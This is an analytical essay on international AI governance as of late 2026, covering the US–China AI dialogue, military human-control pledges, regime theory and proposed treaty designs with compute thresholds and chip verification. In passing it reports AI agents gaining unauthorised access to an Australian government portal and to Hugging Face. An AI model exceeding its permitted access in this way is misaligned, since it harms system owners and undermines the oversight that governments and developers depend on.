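By late November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI's risks and, according to the United States, to keep people involved in major military decisions. Other governments had issued declarations, created UN bodies and negotiated a treaty. These arrangements form a regime only if states' expectations have converged on their terms.

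### The main arrangements

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under these principles, which have no legal force, AI should be safe, transparent and respectful of human rights. China is not a member, but it accepted principles drawn from the same text at the G20 in 2019.

At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the United States and others, but not China, promised to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no such thresholds. China signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States refused. Both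 countries and more than 80 others endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, but it was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must assess the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and offer remedies to people whose rights it harms. The Biden administration signed the convention, but it binds only states that ratify it. China has not signed. The convention excludes national defence, allows an exemption for national security and lets each party choose how to deal with private companies, which build most frontier models.

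In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which covers military AI. A month later an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

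Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. In September 2026, a foreign reporter quoted in Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) described it as recently founded. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai that July.

| Arrangement | Principles | Norms | Rules | Procedures | Discretion removed |
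|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | AI should benefit people and respect their rights | Those who build or run AI should keep it safe and answer for it | None precise enough to check | Governments compare policies and revise the text | Very little |
| Summit declarations | The most capable models may cause catastrophic harm (Bletchley) | Governments should cooperate on safety and, in later texts, on access | None | A new host and a new text each time | None in law |
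| Council of Europe convention | AI must be compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Parties should prevent harm to these and offer remedies | Assess risks; where appropriate, tell people when they are dealing with a machine | A conference of the parties, and regular reports | Some freedom over how public bodies use AI, after ratification |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Governments need shared evidence about AI | States should discuss AI together | None on AI systems | A yearly scientific report and a yearly meeting | None |
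| World AI Cooperation Organization | All countries should share in AI's development | Members should help poorer countries build capacity | None in the original proposal | A standing body, which China proposed to base in Shanghai | None in the original proposal |
| US–China dialogue | AI creates risks for both countries | People should keep control of AI; each side should alert the other to serious incidents | None published | Meetings and an incident channel | On the American account, the freedom to let AI launch a major military operation |

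The convention has the most developed rules, but it does not include China or cover military AI. The US–China dialogue includes the two countries that matter most for advanced AI but has no published rules.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. At a meeting that November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Both the White House statement and the official Chinese summary of the meeting included this point.

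The official talks then lapsed. Xiao, deputy director of CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, found it remarkable in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without any. Scholars and former officials kept meeting. More than 30 participants worked through scenarios at a session in Dubai in November 2025, partly to understand what each side meant by "loss of control", according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

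Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The chairmen were Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN.

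Xi visited Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account of what the two sides had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The table shows them alongside the accounts of the November meeting.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks, September | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
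| Purpose, September | To exchange views on SI's risks and benefits | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Next exchange, September | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel, September | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | A person must be involved before a major military operation begins (Bessent) | AI must always remain under human control (Xi) |
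| Further steps, November | "joint guardrails" (Trump) | More communication and coordination on AI's safety risks (Xi) |

The September texts differ only on the name, and they contain very little detail. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent suggested that later talks could cover agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Trump also set a limit, saying in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the United States leads by a year or more and that a country in the lead does not "open it up".

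China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, wanted the talks to go further and called on China and the United States to discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 23 October 2026).

Bessent described a narrower programme in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that American and Chinese interests and approaches would not always match. Comparing test methods would be a modest step forward, since governments that measure danger differently could not easily agree on which models to limit.

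Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States had tightened its chip rules. The next day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish guardrails for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but nobody announced what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. Days earlier, at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal with Xi, which would also fit the American vote against the UN panel.

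UDN reported that the two governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next official dialogue, but there is no confirmation that it took place. The leaders did discuss AI in Shenzhen, and in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), The Korea Times had taken the White House's promise of an exchange "by November" to refer to that meeting. But the work Bessent had described requires people who test models, so a conversation between presidents could not accomplish it.

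The choice of officials may also limit the results. Because the talks are part of the trade negotiations, two economic policymakers lead a discussion that includes military command and model testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines technical expertise, authority over national security and access to the top leaders. Combining the AI and trade talks makes side-payments easier, because the same people can trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks.

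### Human control of military decisions

The claim that Trump and Xi agreed on military AI comes from Bessent, who made it on CNBC on 20 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways, with different meanings. In one version, people should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In another, AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". In a third, nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

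The first version could require a person to approve every shot an air defence system fires at incoming missiles. Under the third, a commander could order an operation and leave the individual strikes to machines. None of the versions defines "involved", which could describe both an officer who studies the evidence for ten minutes and one who presses a button when a screen prompts him. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warns that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

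The Chinese account of the meeting is broader and vaguer. According to Global Times (2026), which cites Xinhua, Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He did not mention military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, a week after the talks, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

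Bessent's account is still plausible, because a general principle of human control would cover military decisions and China's defence ministry had argued in March for human control of weapons. But an unwritten understanding is a weak basis for shared expectations. Trump and Xi may each know what the other meant, while their generals know only what Bessent said in a television interview. If China later let a machine order an attack, it could deny having agreed to anything more specific than Xi's general statement.

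The nuclear understanding of 2024 is narrower but stronger. Both governments put it in writing, and it is simple in the way Schelling thought "no gas" was, because the use of a nuclear weapon is easier to recognise than a "major" operation. It also requires little of them, since neither is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war. As with a shallow treaty, compliance would therefore not show that the understanding had changed their behaviour.

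### "Super Intelligence" and "AI"

The White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and Trump later claimed that Xi liked the term. The Chinese government's September text used "AI" throughout, as did Xi and Wang afterwards.

For now the difference in terms has little practical effect, because Trump applies "SI" to the same systems that everyone else calls AI. He prefers it because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The difference is a little more worrying as a sign of how the governments report their agreements. If the United States announces that China has accepted a term and China does not use it, other governments have less reason to trust the American account of what Xi accepted on military decisions.

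The wording would matter much more if a rule depended on it. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" (SI) for a system that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" might not cover an ordinary agent breaking into a hospital's network, which would clearly be an AI incident.

A similar problem arose with the 1972 SALT arms control agreement. The superpowers promised not to convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but never agreed on what made a missile heavy. The United States announced a definition that the Soviet Union did not accept. When the Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was too large by the American definition, many Americans called this cheating, although no agreed rule forbade it.

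### Complaints and justifications

Shared expectations should be visible in how governments react when a state violates a norm. For advanced AI, the clearest candidate for such a norm is that people, not machines, should make major military decisions. The United States and China would be the states sharing it, and an attack started by a machine without human approval would clearly violate it.

The closest thing to an accusation that a state had breached shared expectations came in March 2026, before the Shenzhen meeting. The Pentagon had reportedly demanded unrestricted military access to American companies' AI, and Chinese media reported that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, objected to letting AI "excessively affect war decisions" and to giving algorithms power over life and death (TRT World, *China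 warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). He argued that this weakens accountability in war and risks a loss of control over the technology.

Jiang went beyond China's interests by citing a standard that he thought every military should meet, but he presented it as Beijing's belief, not as something Washington had accepted. The 2024 understanding would not have helped him because it covered only nuclear weapons. An American reply that accepted the standard and argued that officers had stayed in control would be a better sign of a shared norm. Such a reply would not have been difficult to write, because a 2023 Pentagon directive required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

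In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons by a list of features, one of which was that the weapon could not be stopped once it had started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the definition restricts China little. Two governments can therefore both endorse human control while one applies it to almost every targeting system and the other to almost none.

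American complaints about Chinese AI have appealed even less to shared rules. On 20 November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using for cyber operations, and concluded that American laboratories must keep their lead. He did not ask China to account for the models or claim that it had broken a commitment by allowing their release.

China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the chip rules of 16 November. He Weiwen, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, wanted the United States to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced. This dispute is about economic damage and might support a claim under trade rules, but it does not depend on any shared norm about AI. Other accusations concern companies. The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight* reports that a social media account linked to Chinese state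 television accused Anthropic of covertly monitoring users.

In these exchanges, governments complained about harm without claiming that anyone had broken an obligation, which is some evidence against a shared understanding. That evidence is limited because the Shenzhen understanding was only days old by late November and the incident channel had no known record of use. Outsiders would also have difficulty seeing a breach of either.

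An accident could provide a better test. ChinaTechNews reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese ministry in the same way, and Washington promptly used the channel to explain what had happened and what the company had changed, it would be acting as if it owed Beijing an account. Beijing's response would be equally informative. It would suggest a common standard if Beijing accepted a credible explanation but rejected a poor one. If Beijing retaliated regardless of the explanation, that would suggest the channel had only helped the two governments argue faster.

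### Whether AI governance is a regime complex

In an article about seeds and other plant genetic material, Kal Raustiala and David Victor (2004) introduced the idea of a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions on one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. For most of the 20th century, governments treated this material as a common heritage that anyone could collect. As biotechnology made genes more valuable, companies sought patents on them, and developing countries claimed ownership of what grew on their land. Governments dealt with these claims in the UN's food organisation, the biodiversity convention, the trade regime and a separate convention on plant varieties, and no one had authority to decide which rules took priority.

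Raustiala and Victor expected a regime complex to develop differently from a single regime. Negotiators have to work around existing agreements. Governments take an issue to the forum where they expect the best result, and may promote a conflicting rule in one forum to force a change in another. They often sort out the conflicts after the negotiations, while carrying out the rules.

Jonas Tallberg, Eva Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described AI governance as an emerging regime complex. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick (2024) also expected a regime complex, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They doubted that governments would hand AI to a single world agency, because AI raises many different problems and states want different things.

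The description fits how governments choose among forums. The reporter quoted by Sputnik thought the new bilateral talks reflected an American preference for limited cooperation on safety and warnings between particular parties, and asked whether China was giving up its broader, multilateral approach. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replies in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) that the UN should remain the main channel and that China is also willing to talk to the United States directly. China also has its own organisation, so it can raise development, universal rules and military risk each in a separate forum. The United States has fewer forums because it rejected a governing role for the UN, but it can insist on bilateral talks with China.

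The comparison with plant genes is weaker for rules. A patent that the trade regime protected could conflict with a developing country's claim under the biodiversity convention. Most of the AI arrangements are not specific enough to conflict with anything else. A government can endorse the OECD principles, the New Delhi declaration and the UN dialogue without choosing between them. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention do contain legal duties, but their members wrote them to be compatible. AI therefore has the overlapping institutions of a regime complex, but so far few of the legal conflicts that interested Raustiala and Victor.

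### Whether soft pledges help

Daniel Drezner argued in 2009 that adding institutions can weaken all of them. A single agreement gives governments an obvious point to converge on. When there are several, a government can follow the one that is least demanding for it and still claim to be in good standing. Powerful states benefit most, because they have enough lawyers and diplomats to work in every forum and can leave one if they dislike its decisions.

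The statements on human control illustrate this danger. A government accused of giving a machine too much authority could reply that it had promised human control only over nuclear weapons, or only over the launch of major operations. If it can choose which promise counts, it is held only to the weakest. The summits lost focus in a similar way. Governments moved from catastrophic harm at Bletchley to thresholds for severe risk at Seoul, then turned mainly to inclusion and access before they had produced the thresholds. More countries endorsed the later texts, which were no more demanding than the earlier ones.

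Defenders of soft commitments reply that governments need a chance to practise. For example, in 1989 the UN's food and environment bodies introduced a voluntary procedure that let countries refuse imports of certain hazardous pesticides and other chemicals. Exporting governments were supposed to respect these decisions. Officials learned how to run the procedure and which substances caused disputes. In 1998 governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention, which made the procedure binding.

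The same process has happened on a smaller scale in AI. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023, and negotiators used very similar wording in the Council of Europe's convention and the EU's AI Act. At Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and a California law of 2025 required large developers to do so. In both cases lawmakers could copy wording and practices that people had already tried.

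Some of these successes may be due to selection, because governments probably turn soft commitments into law most readily where they already agree and give up little by doing so. Importing countries wanted protection from dangerous pesticides, and exporters could accept the paperwork without risking an attack. The 2015 norms for cyberspace, which concern conduct between military rivals, were still voluntary more than a decade later.

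Drezner's objection also needs some adjustment for AI, because pledges can dilute an expectation only if one exists, and the United States and China had no firm expectation of mutual restraint on advanced AI before the summits began. The greater risk is that announcing another dialogue lets leaders appear to have acted and reduces the pressure for a limit. Soft commitments are more useful when each new text reuses the terms of the last and settles something the last left open. The definition of an AI system meets both conditions. The US–China statements could meet them if officials agreed on which incidents to report, but Bessent's several versions cover a wider subject than the nuclear understanding of 2024, and the limit they describe is less certain.

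### The components in place

Agreement is widest on principles. The United States, China and most other governments have endorsed statements that AI carries serious risks, and both the United States and China favour some form of human control. They do not share a belief that the race itself is dangerous. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". ChinaTechNews reports that earlier in the autumn he had dismissed fears of human extinction as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese media had treated the same warnings as a way to help the United States. Each side suspected that talk of danger was a trick to slow it down, which makes it harder to agree that both should slow down.

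The United States and China share one fairly clear norm, that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They are moving towards a second, that each should warn the other of serious incidents. OECD and Council of Europe members have a fuller set of norms on rights, transparency and accountability, but those concern how people use AI. No group of states has accepted a norm limiting how capable a system its companies or armed forces may build.

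The laws of the European Union contain specific rules on AI, as does the Council of Europe's convention for states that ratify it. The United States and China have published no such rules for each other. There are many procedures for talks, but the two governments have no agreed way to adopt a rule together, interpret it or decide whether one of them has broken it.

In Levy and colleagues' classification, the nuclear norm is closest to a tacit regime, in which expectations converge without formal rules. Expectations about advanced AI as a whole have not converged that far. Nor is there a dead-letter regime, which would require explicit rules that states ignore. The incident channel is probably the easiest place to start writing rules. Officials could define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting it and list what a report must contain, without either country having to stop developing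 anything.

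## What an AI regime would take out of states' hands

Researchers have designed regimes that would stop countries from building some AI systems, which rules for the incident channel between Washington and Beijing would not do. No government has adopted any of these designs. They differ most in which choices they would take away from governments.

### Three designs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license its own AI developers and data centres, and the organisation would check whether each country's laws and enforcement met a common standard. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The proposal does not cover AI that a state builds for its armed forces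 or intelligence services. It borrows from civil aviation, where China, for example, recognises a foreign pilot's licence only if the issuing country's requirements meet the international minimum.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews such proposals and recommends a conditional treaty, which would let development continue unless a model proved too dangerous. Developers would submit large models to audits during training. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would judge the risk, and governments would have to pause development of any model whose risk the institutes found unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

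The strictest design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose researchers think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while leaving existing systems in use.

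All three designs use compute thresholds, measured in the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. The number 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros. The H100 in the table is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| | National certification | Conditional treaty | Superintelligence draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing or deploying a large model, or running a large data centre | Training a large model | Training a model, owning a cluster of AI chips, or doing restricted research |
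| Thresholds | 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 data-centre chips, both as examples | No figure; the safety institutes would choose one | Approval needed above 10²² operations; ban above 10²⁴, or above 10²³ for further training of an older model; inspection of clusters more powerful than 16 H100s |
| Who decides | National regulators license firms; the organisation certifies countries | Safety institutes judge models; states enforce pauses | A technical body under a council of the United States and China, each with a veto |
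| Penalties | Loss of certification, and with it trade in AI goods and possibly chips | None specified for states | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack |
| Position of a state that leaves | It faces the trade restrictions; if it is a major market, others may follow it out | Not specified | It loses access to members' chips, and members may still attack a project they believe is aimed at superintelligence |
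| Main choice removed | Leaving civilian AI unregulated while trading freely in it | Continuing with a model that the institutes judge too dangerous | Training a larger general-purpose model, or keeping a sizeable cluster uninspected |

A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice and is then no longer bound by it. A state outside the superintelligence agreement would not be subject to inspections, but members could still use force against it to enforce the prohibition. The nuclear treaty also lets a state build up its capacity as a member and then leave. To address this, the draft agreement would let the council cap chip production and would require the council's approval for every sale of chipmaking machines, after it considered whether the buyer might withdraw.

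The designs also differ in obligation, precision and delegation, the three dimensions of legal rules described earlier.

| | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| National certification | Low in law, since it can work without a treaty, but costly to ignore | Medium: it has sample figures, but states must still agree on the standards | Medium: the organisation certifies, but states impose the penalties |
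| Conditional treaty | High | Low: it defines neither the threshold nor unacceptable risk | Medium: the institutes have wide powers, but most are part of a government |
| Superintelligence draft | High | High for compute and deadlines, lower for research | Low for the United States and China, high for everyone else |

Certification imposes only a weak legal obligation, so it relies on trade to compensate. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that have written the trade restrictions into their own law, to keep members from leaving it to one another to punish violators. Penalties would then apply automatically, and governments would have to make a political effort to avoid imposing them.

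The evidence for this approach is less encouraging than it looks. Trager and colleagues point out that airlines had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded the world aviation body, and 23 in 2019, despite carrying thousands of times as many passengers. But aircraft also improved enormously over that period, which may explain part of the fall. They also support enforcement through trade by citing Hoffman and colleagues on the success of treaties about trade, but that success does not show that trade penalties would work as well in a treaty about AI.

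The conditional treaty is imprecise partly because the science behind it is still imprecise. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's safety institute does not believe current tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite research suggesting that each institute may be able to test in depth only the models developed in its own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on American models, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on Chinese ones.

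### One government and one training run

Suppose Japan has joined the superintelligence agreement and wants to train a national language model. It first plans a run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations, about as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The agreement bans runs of that size. The agreement's technical body may exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology, but the United States or China can veto the exemption. Japan therefore reduces the run to 5 × 10²³ operations, which 160 H100 chips could complete in about five weeks at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

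Japan must already keep these chips in a declared facility and send the technical body an updated register of them at least every 90 days. Before training begins, it must declare all the code, all the training data and the expected number of operations. The body's staff may examine this material under supervision and can reject the run if Japan does not give them enough access.

American and Chinese inspectors then check the plan at the site. They make sure the code uses only approved methods, since an unfamiliar one could be a sign of banned research. Both countries' inspectors must approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse or demand changes. During training, the technical body can request copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it shows worrying abilities.

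If the Chinese inspectors refuse, Japan can formally object to how China is applying the agreement. China must acknowledge the objection within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. Japan can then appeal to the council, but the council acts by consensus, and at the start its only members are the United States and China. China could therefore block a ruling against its own inspectors.

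If Japan trained the model anyway and the council found a violation, the council could require more monitoring, make Japan give up chips or call for sanctions. Under the draft, unauthorised development beyond the training limits is also presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Any member with credible evidence of such an attempt may take "protective actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on the hardware. The member should try other measures first unless the matter is urgent, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the conditions, so Japan would have given up its right to retaliate as well as its right to train the model.

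The United States would face the same approval process, and a Chinese inspector could stop an American company's run. But the council must also agree unanimously to any challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, so the United States and China could each block one on their own territory. Each would have to rely on its intelligence services to watch the other, and the final penalty for either would be an attack on a nuclear power. The rules would therefore be harder to enforce against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, than against countries like Japan.

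### What verification can reveal

Inspectors would need to know whether a country has undeclared chips and what it is doing with the declared ones. The table draws mainly on Scher and colleagues, though some of its speed and certainty ratings are judgements.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | Speed | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales | How many new chips exist and who has them | Almost immediate, once factories and sellers report | High for new chips, lower for those already sold |
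| Data centres | Where the large clusters are | Days or weeks for the largest | High for sites with 100,000 chips, fairly high for 10,000, unclear for 1,000, low for fewer than 100 |
| Power use, heat and network traffic | Whether a site is busy, with some clues about the type of work | Continuous, with sensors in place | Moderate, because activity is easier to see than its purpose |
| Work on declared chips | Whether the operator is training a new model or running an old one | Continuous, with inspectors on site | High with full access, lower at sensitive sites |
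| Staff | Secret projects and banned research | Unpredictable | Varies with the witness |

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Older chips are harder to find, especially if smugglers have moved them without leaving records.

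Inspectors could also tell training from inference (running a finished model), because training with the methods of 2025 needed much faster connections between chips. They could therefore limit those connections, or repeat a declared job to check that it gives the same result. Chips that monitor themselves would reduce the need for visits, but Scher and colleagues think versions able to resist a competent state are two to five years away.

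People can reveal activity that hardware monitoring misses. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. If many of them stopped publishing or changed jobs together, other governments would have reason to ask questions. The draft would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

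A determined state could still evade some of these checks, and false alarms are likely. Suppose that 5 per cent of suspicious sites are breaking the rules, and that a method flags 90 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest. Only about a third of the flagged sites would be violators. That is enough to justify a visit, but if a government bombed every flagged site, about two thirds of its targets would be innocent.

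How quickly states must detect cheating depends on what a cheat could achieve before being caught. In the repeated game described earlier, slow detection weakens cooperation just as impatience does, but the game assumes that others can still punish the cheat once they find out. If a secret project gave one country a decisive advantage before anyone noticed, others could no longer punish it, and even a very patient government would have a reason to cheat.

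A low threshold gives other states more time to find a violation and respond. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁶ operations to train, a hundred times the level at which the draft's ban begins. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would pass the ban level in just over a day but need almost four months to finish the model. The IAEA gains time in the same way when a country holds only low-enriched uranium.

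### Companies as the regulated parties

Theories of regimes usually assume that the state making a promise can carry it out. Private companies develop most advanced AI, so a government that promised restraint would have to impose it on them through domestic law. Congress has done this for other treaties. It passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol.

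If a strict AI agreement led the US government to take over privately owned chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners. A ban on research would also raise free-speech questions. American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret since 1946, even when private citizens work it out for themselves. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing such information but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule was constitutional. The White House accord of September 2026 avoids these problems because it is voluntary, but for the same reason it could not be used to carry out a binding treaty.

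Companies also have secrets that their governments want to protect. Trager and colleagues would therefore have national regulators inspect companies and the international organisation inspect only the regulators. Smaller countries could ask the organisation to inspect their firms. But China would have to trust an American regulator's account of an American company. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared this kind of arrangement to a lift that only the building's owner has inspected.

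A company may also break the rules without its government's knowledge, just as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the company intending it. The superintelligence draft requires a member that discovers a banned run to stop and report it. Doing so would help an honest government distinguish itself from a cheating one. Whether others believed it would depend on how quickly it reported the run and whether it had supervised the company properly.

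### Changing the thresholds

Thresholds go out of date because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a ban initially sets its threshold at a hundredth of the dangerous level, that margin would last a little over four years at the slow rate and about thirteen months at the fast one, which can be less time than it takes to ratify a treaty amendment.

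Members could change the numbers without reopening the treaty, which would be norm-governed change in Ruggie's sense. The Montreal Protocol already lets a two-thirds vote speed up the phase-out of a covered chemical for every member, but adding a new chemical requires an amendment that states must ratify. Some of the AI proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would have governments reconsider the threshold every year, and one paper suggests every couple of months. The proposed starting thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so negotiators would have to resolve a ten-thousandfold difference.

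The superintelligence draft would let the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This is fast enough to keep up with the technology, but either the United States or China could restore the old limit by refusing to approve the change.

The limits can also change only so far before the regime becomes a different one. If the compute needed for training fell by a factor of three each year, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to a single chip in about two and a half years to keep the same protection. A regime for supervising data centres would then be supervising private computers, which few people would regard as a minor change. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable, which is partly why they want to ban research that makes training more efficient.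 The stability of their principles therefore depends on the research ban, which is the least precise part of the draft and the hardest to verify.

### Whether the window is closing

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI before they have decided whether they want to. He recommends protecting that option now, which he considers a relatively small burden, even if governments never use it. He lists 15 developments that could remove it and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. These are continued gains in efficiency, new kinds of AI that need far less compute, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of models that act autonomously.

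He mainly argues that training a model is much easier to control than using it. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it. One of the largest openly available models takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model existed, no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters everywhere instead of a limited number of large ones.

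This is the strongest part of the argument, and the history of nuclear weapons offers little reassurance. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. He was wrong partly because enriched uranium is hard to make and, unlike an AI model, cannot be copied.

The argument about chips is weaker. Barnett thinks that widespread proliferation of hardware might be effectively irreversible, but Scher and colleagues, including Barnett himself, note that AI chips usually last only a few years. If governments tracked all new production, the stock of missing chips would shrink as the old ones wore out. But governments might not have time to wait, because better methods could make the remaining chips more useful. And if there were 10 million chips and governments found 99 per cent of them, the missing 100,000 would still be enough to train a leading model,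 by Barnett's estimate.

He also defines dangerous models very broadly, to include any system that could substantially help to build a catastrophically harmful one, or that someone could modify to do so. He treats existing systems as safe enough to leave in use, but many developers already write code with them. If that counts as substantial help, the window has already closed. If it does not, governments need a test for when it would, and he says it may be impossible to know when they have passed the point of no return. An argument for urgency that gives no date is hard to refute, and could support the same advice in any year. Governments could make the argument easier to test by tracking the number of missing chips and the size of the smallest cluster that can train a model of a given ability.

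Governments also would not lose every kind of control at once. Barnett is concerned with restraint that rivals can verify with high confidence, and he accepts that rules based on legal liability or company reports depend less on monitoring chips. His paper and the superintelligence draft are not independent evidence, because both come from the same institute and he uses the draft as his model of restraint.

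Even so, his argument seriously challenges Leicht's advice to prepare proposals and wait for a crisis. By the time a crisis created the political will for an agreement, the means of verifying it might be gone. Barnett acknowledges that acting early is also risky, because governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it arrives. A register of chips would be less likely to cause stockpiling if governments introduced it for a more limited purpose, such as enforcing existing export controls.

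### Objections to strong designs

Critics can object that a strong regime would concentrate power. Governments would monitor training runs, track researchers and gather AI chips in a few places, all of which an authoritarian leader could abuse. Scher and colleagues accept the risk but think the alternative is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They suggest limiting each authority to a narrow purpose and making its work transparent.

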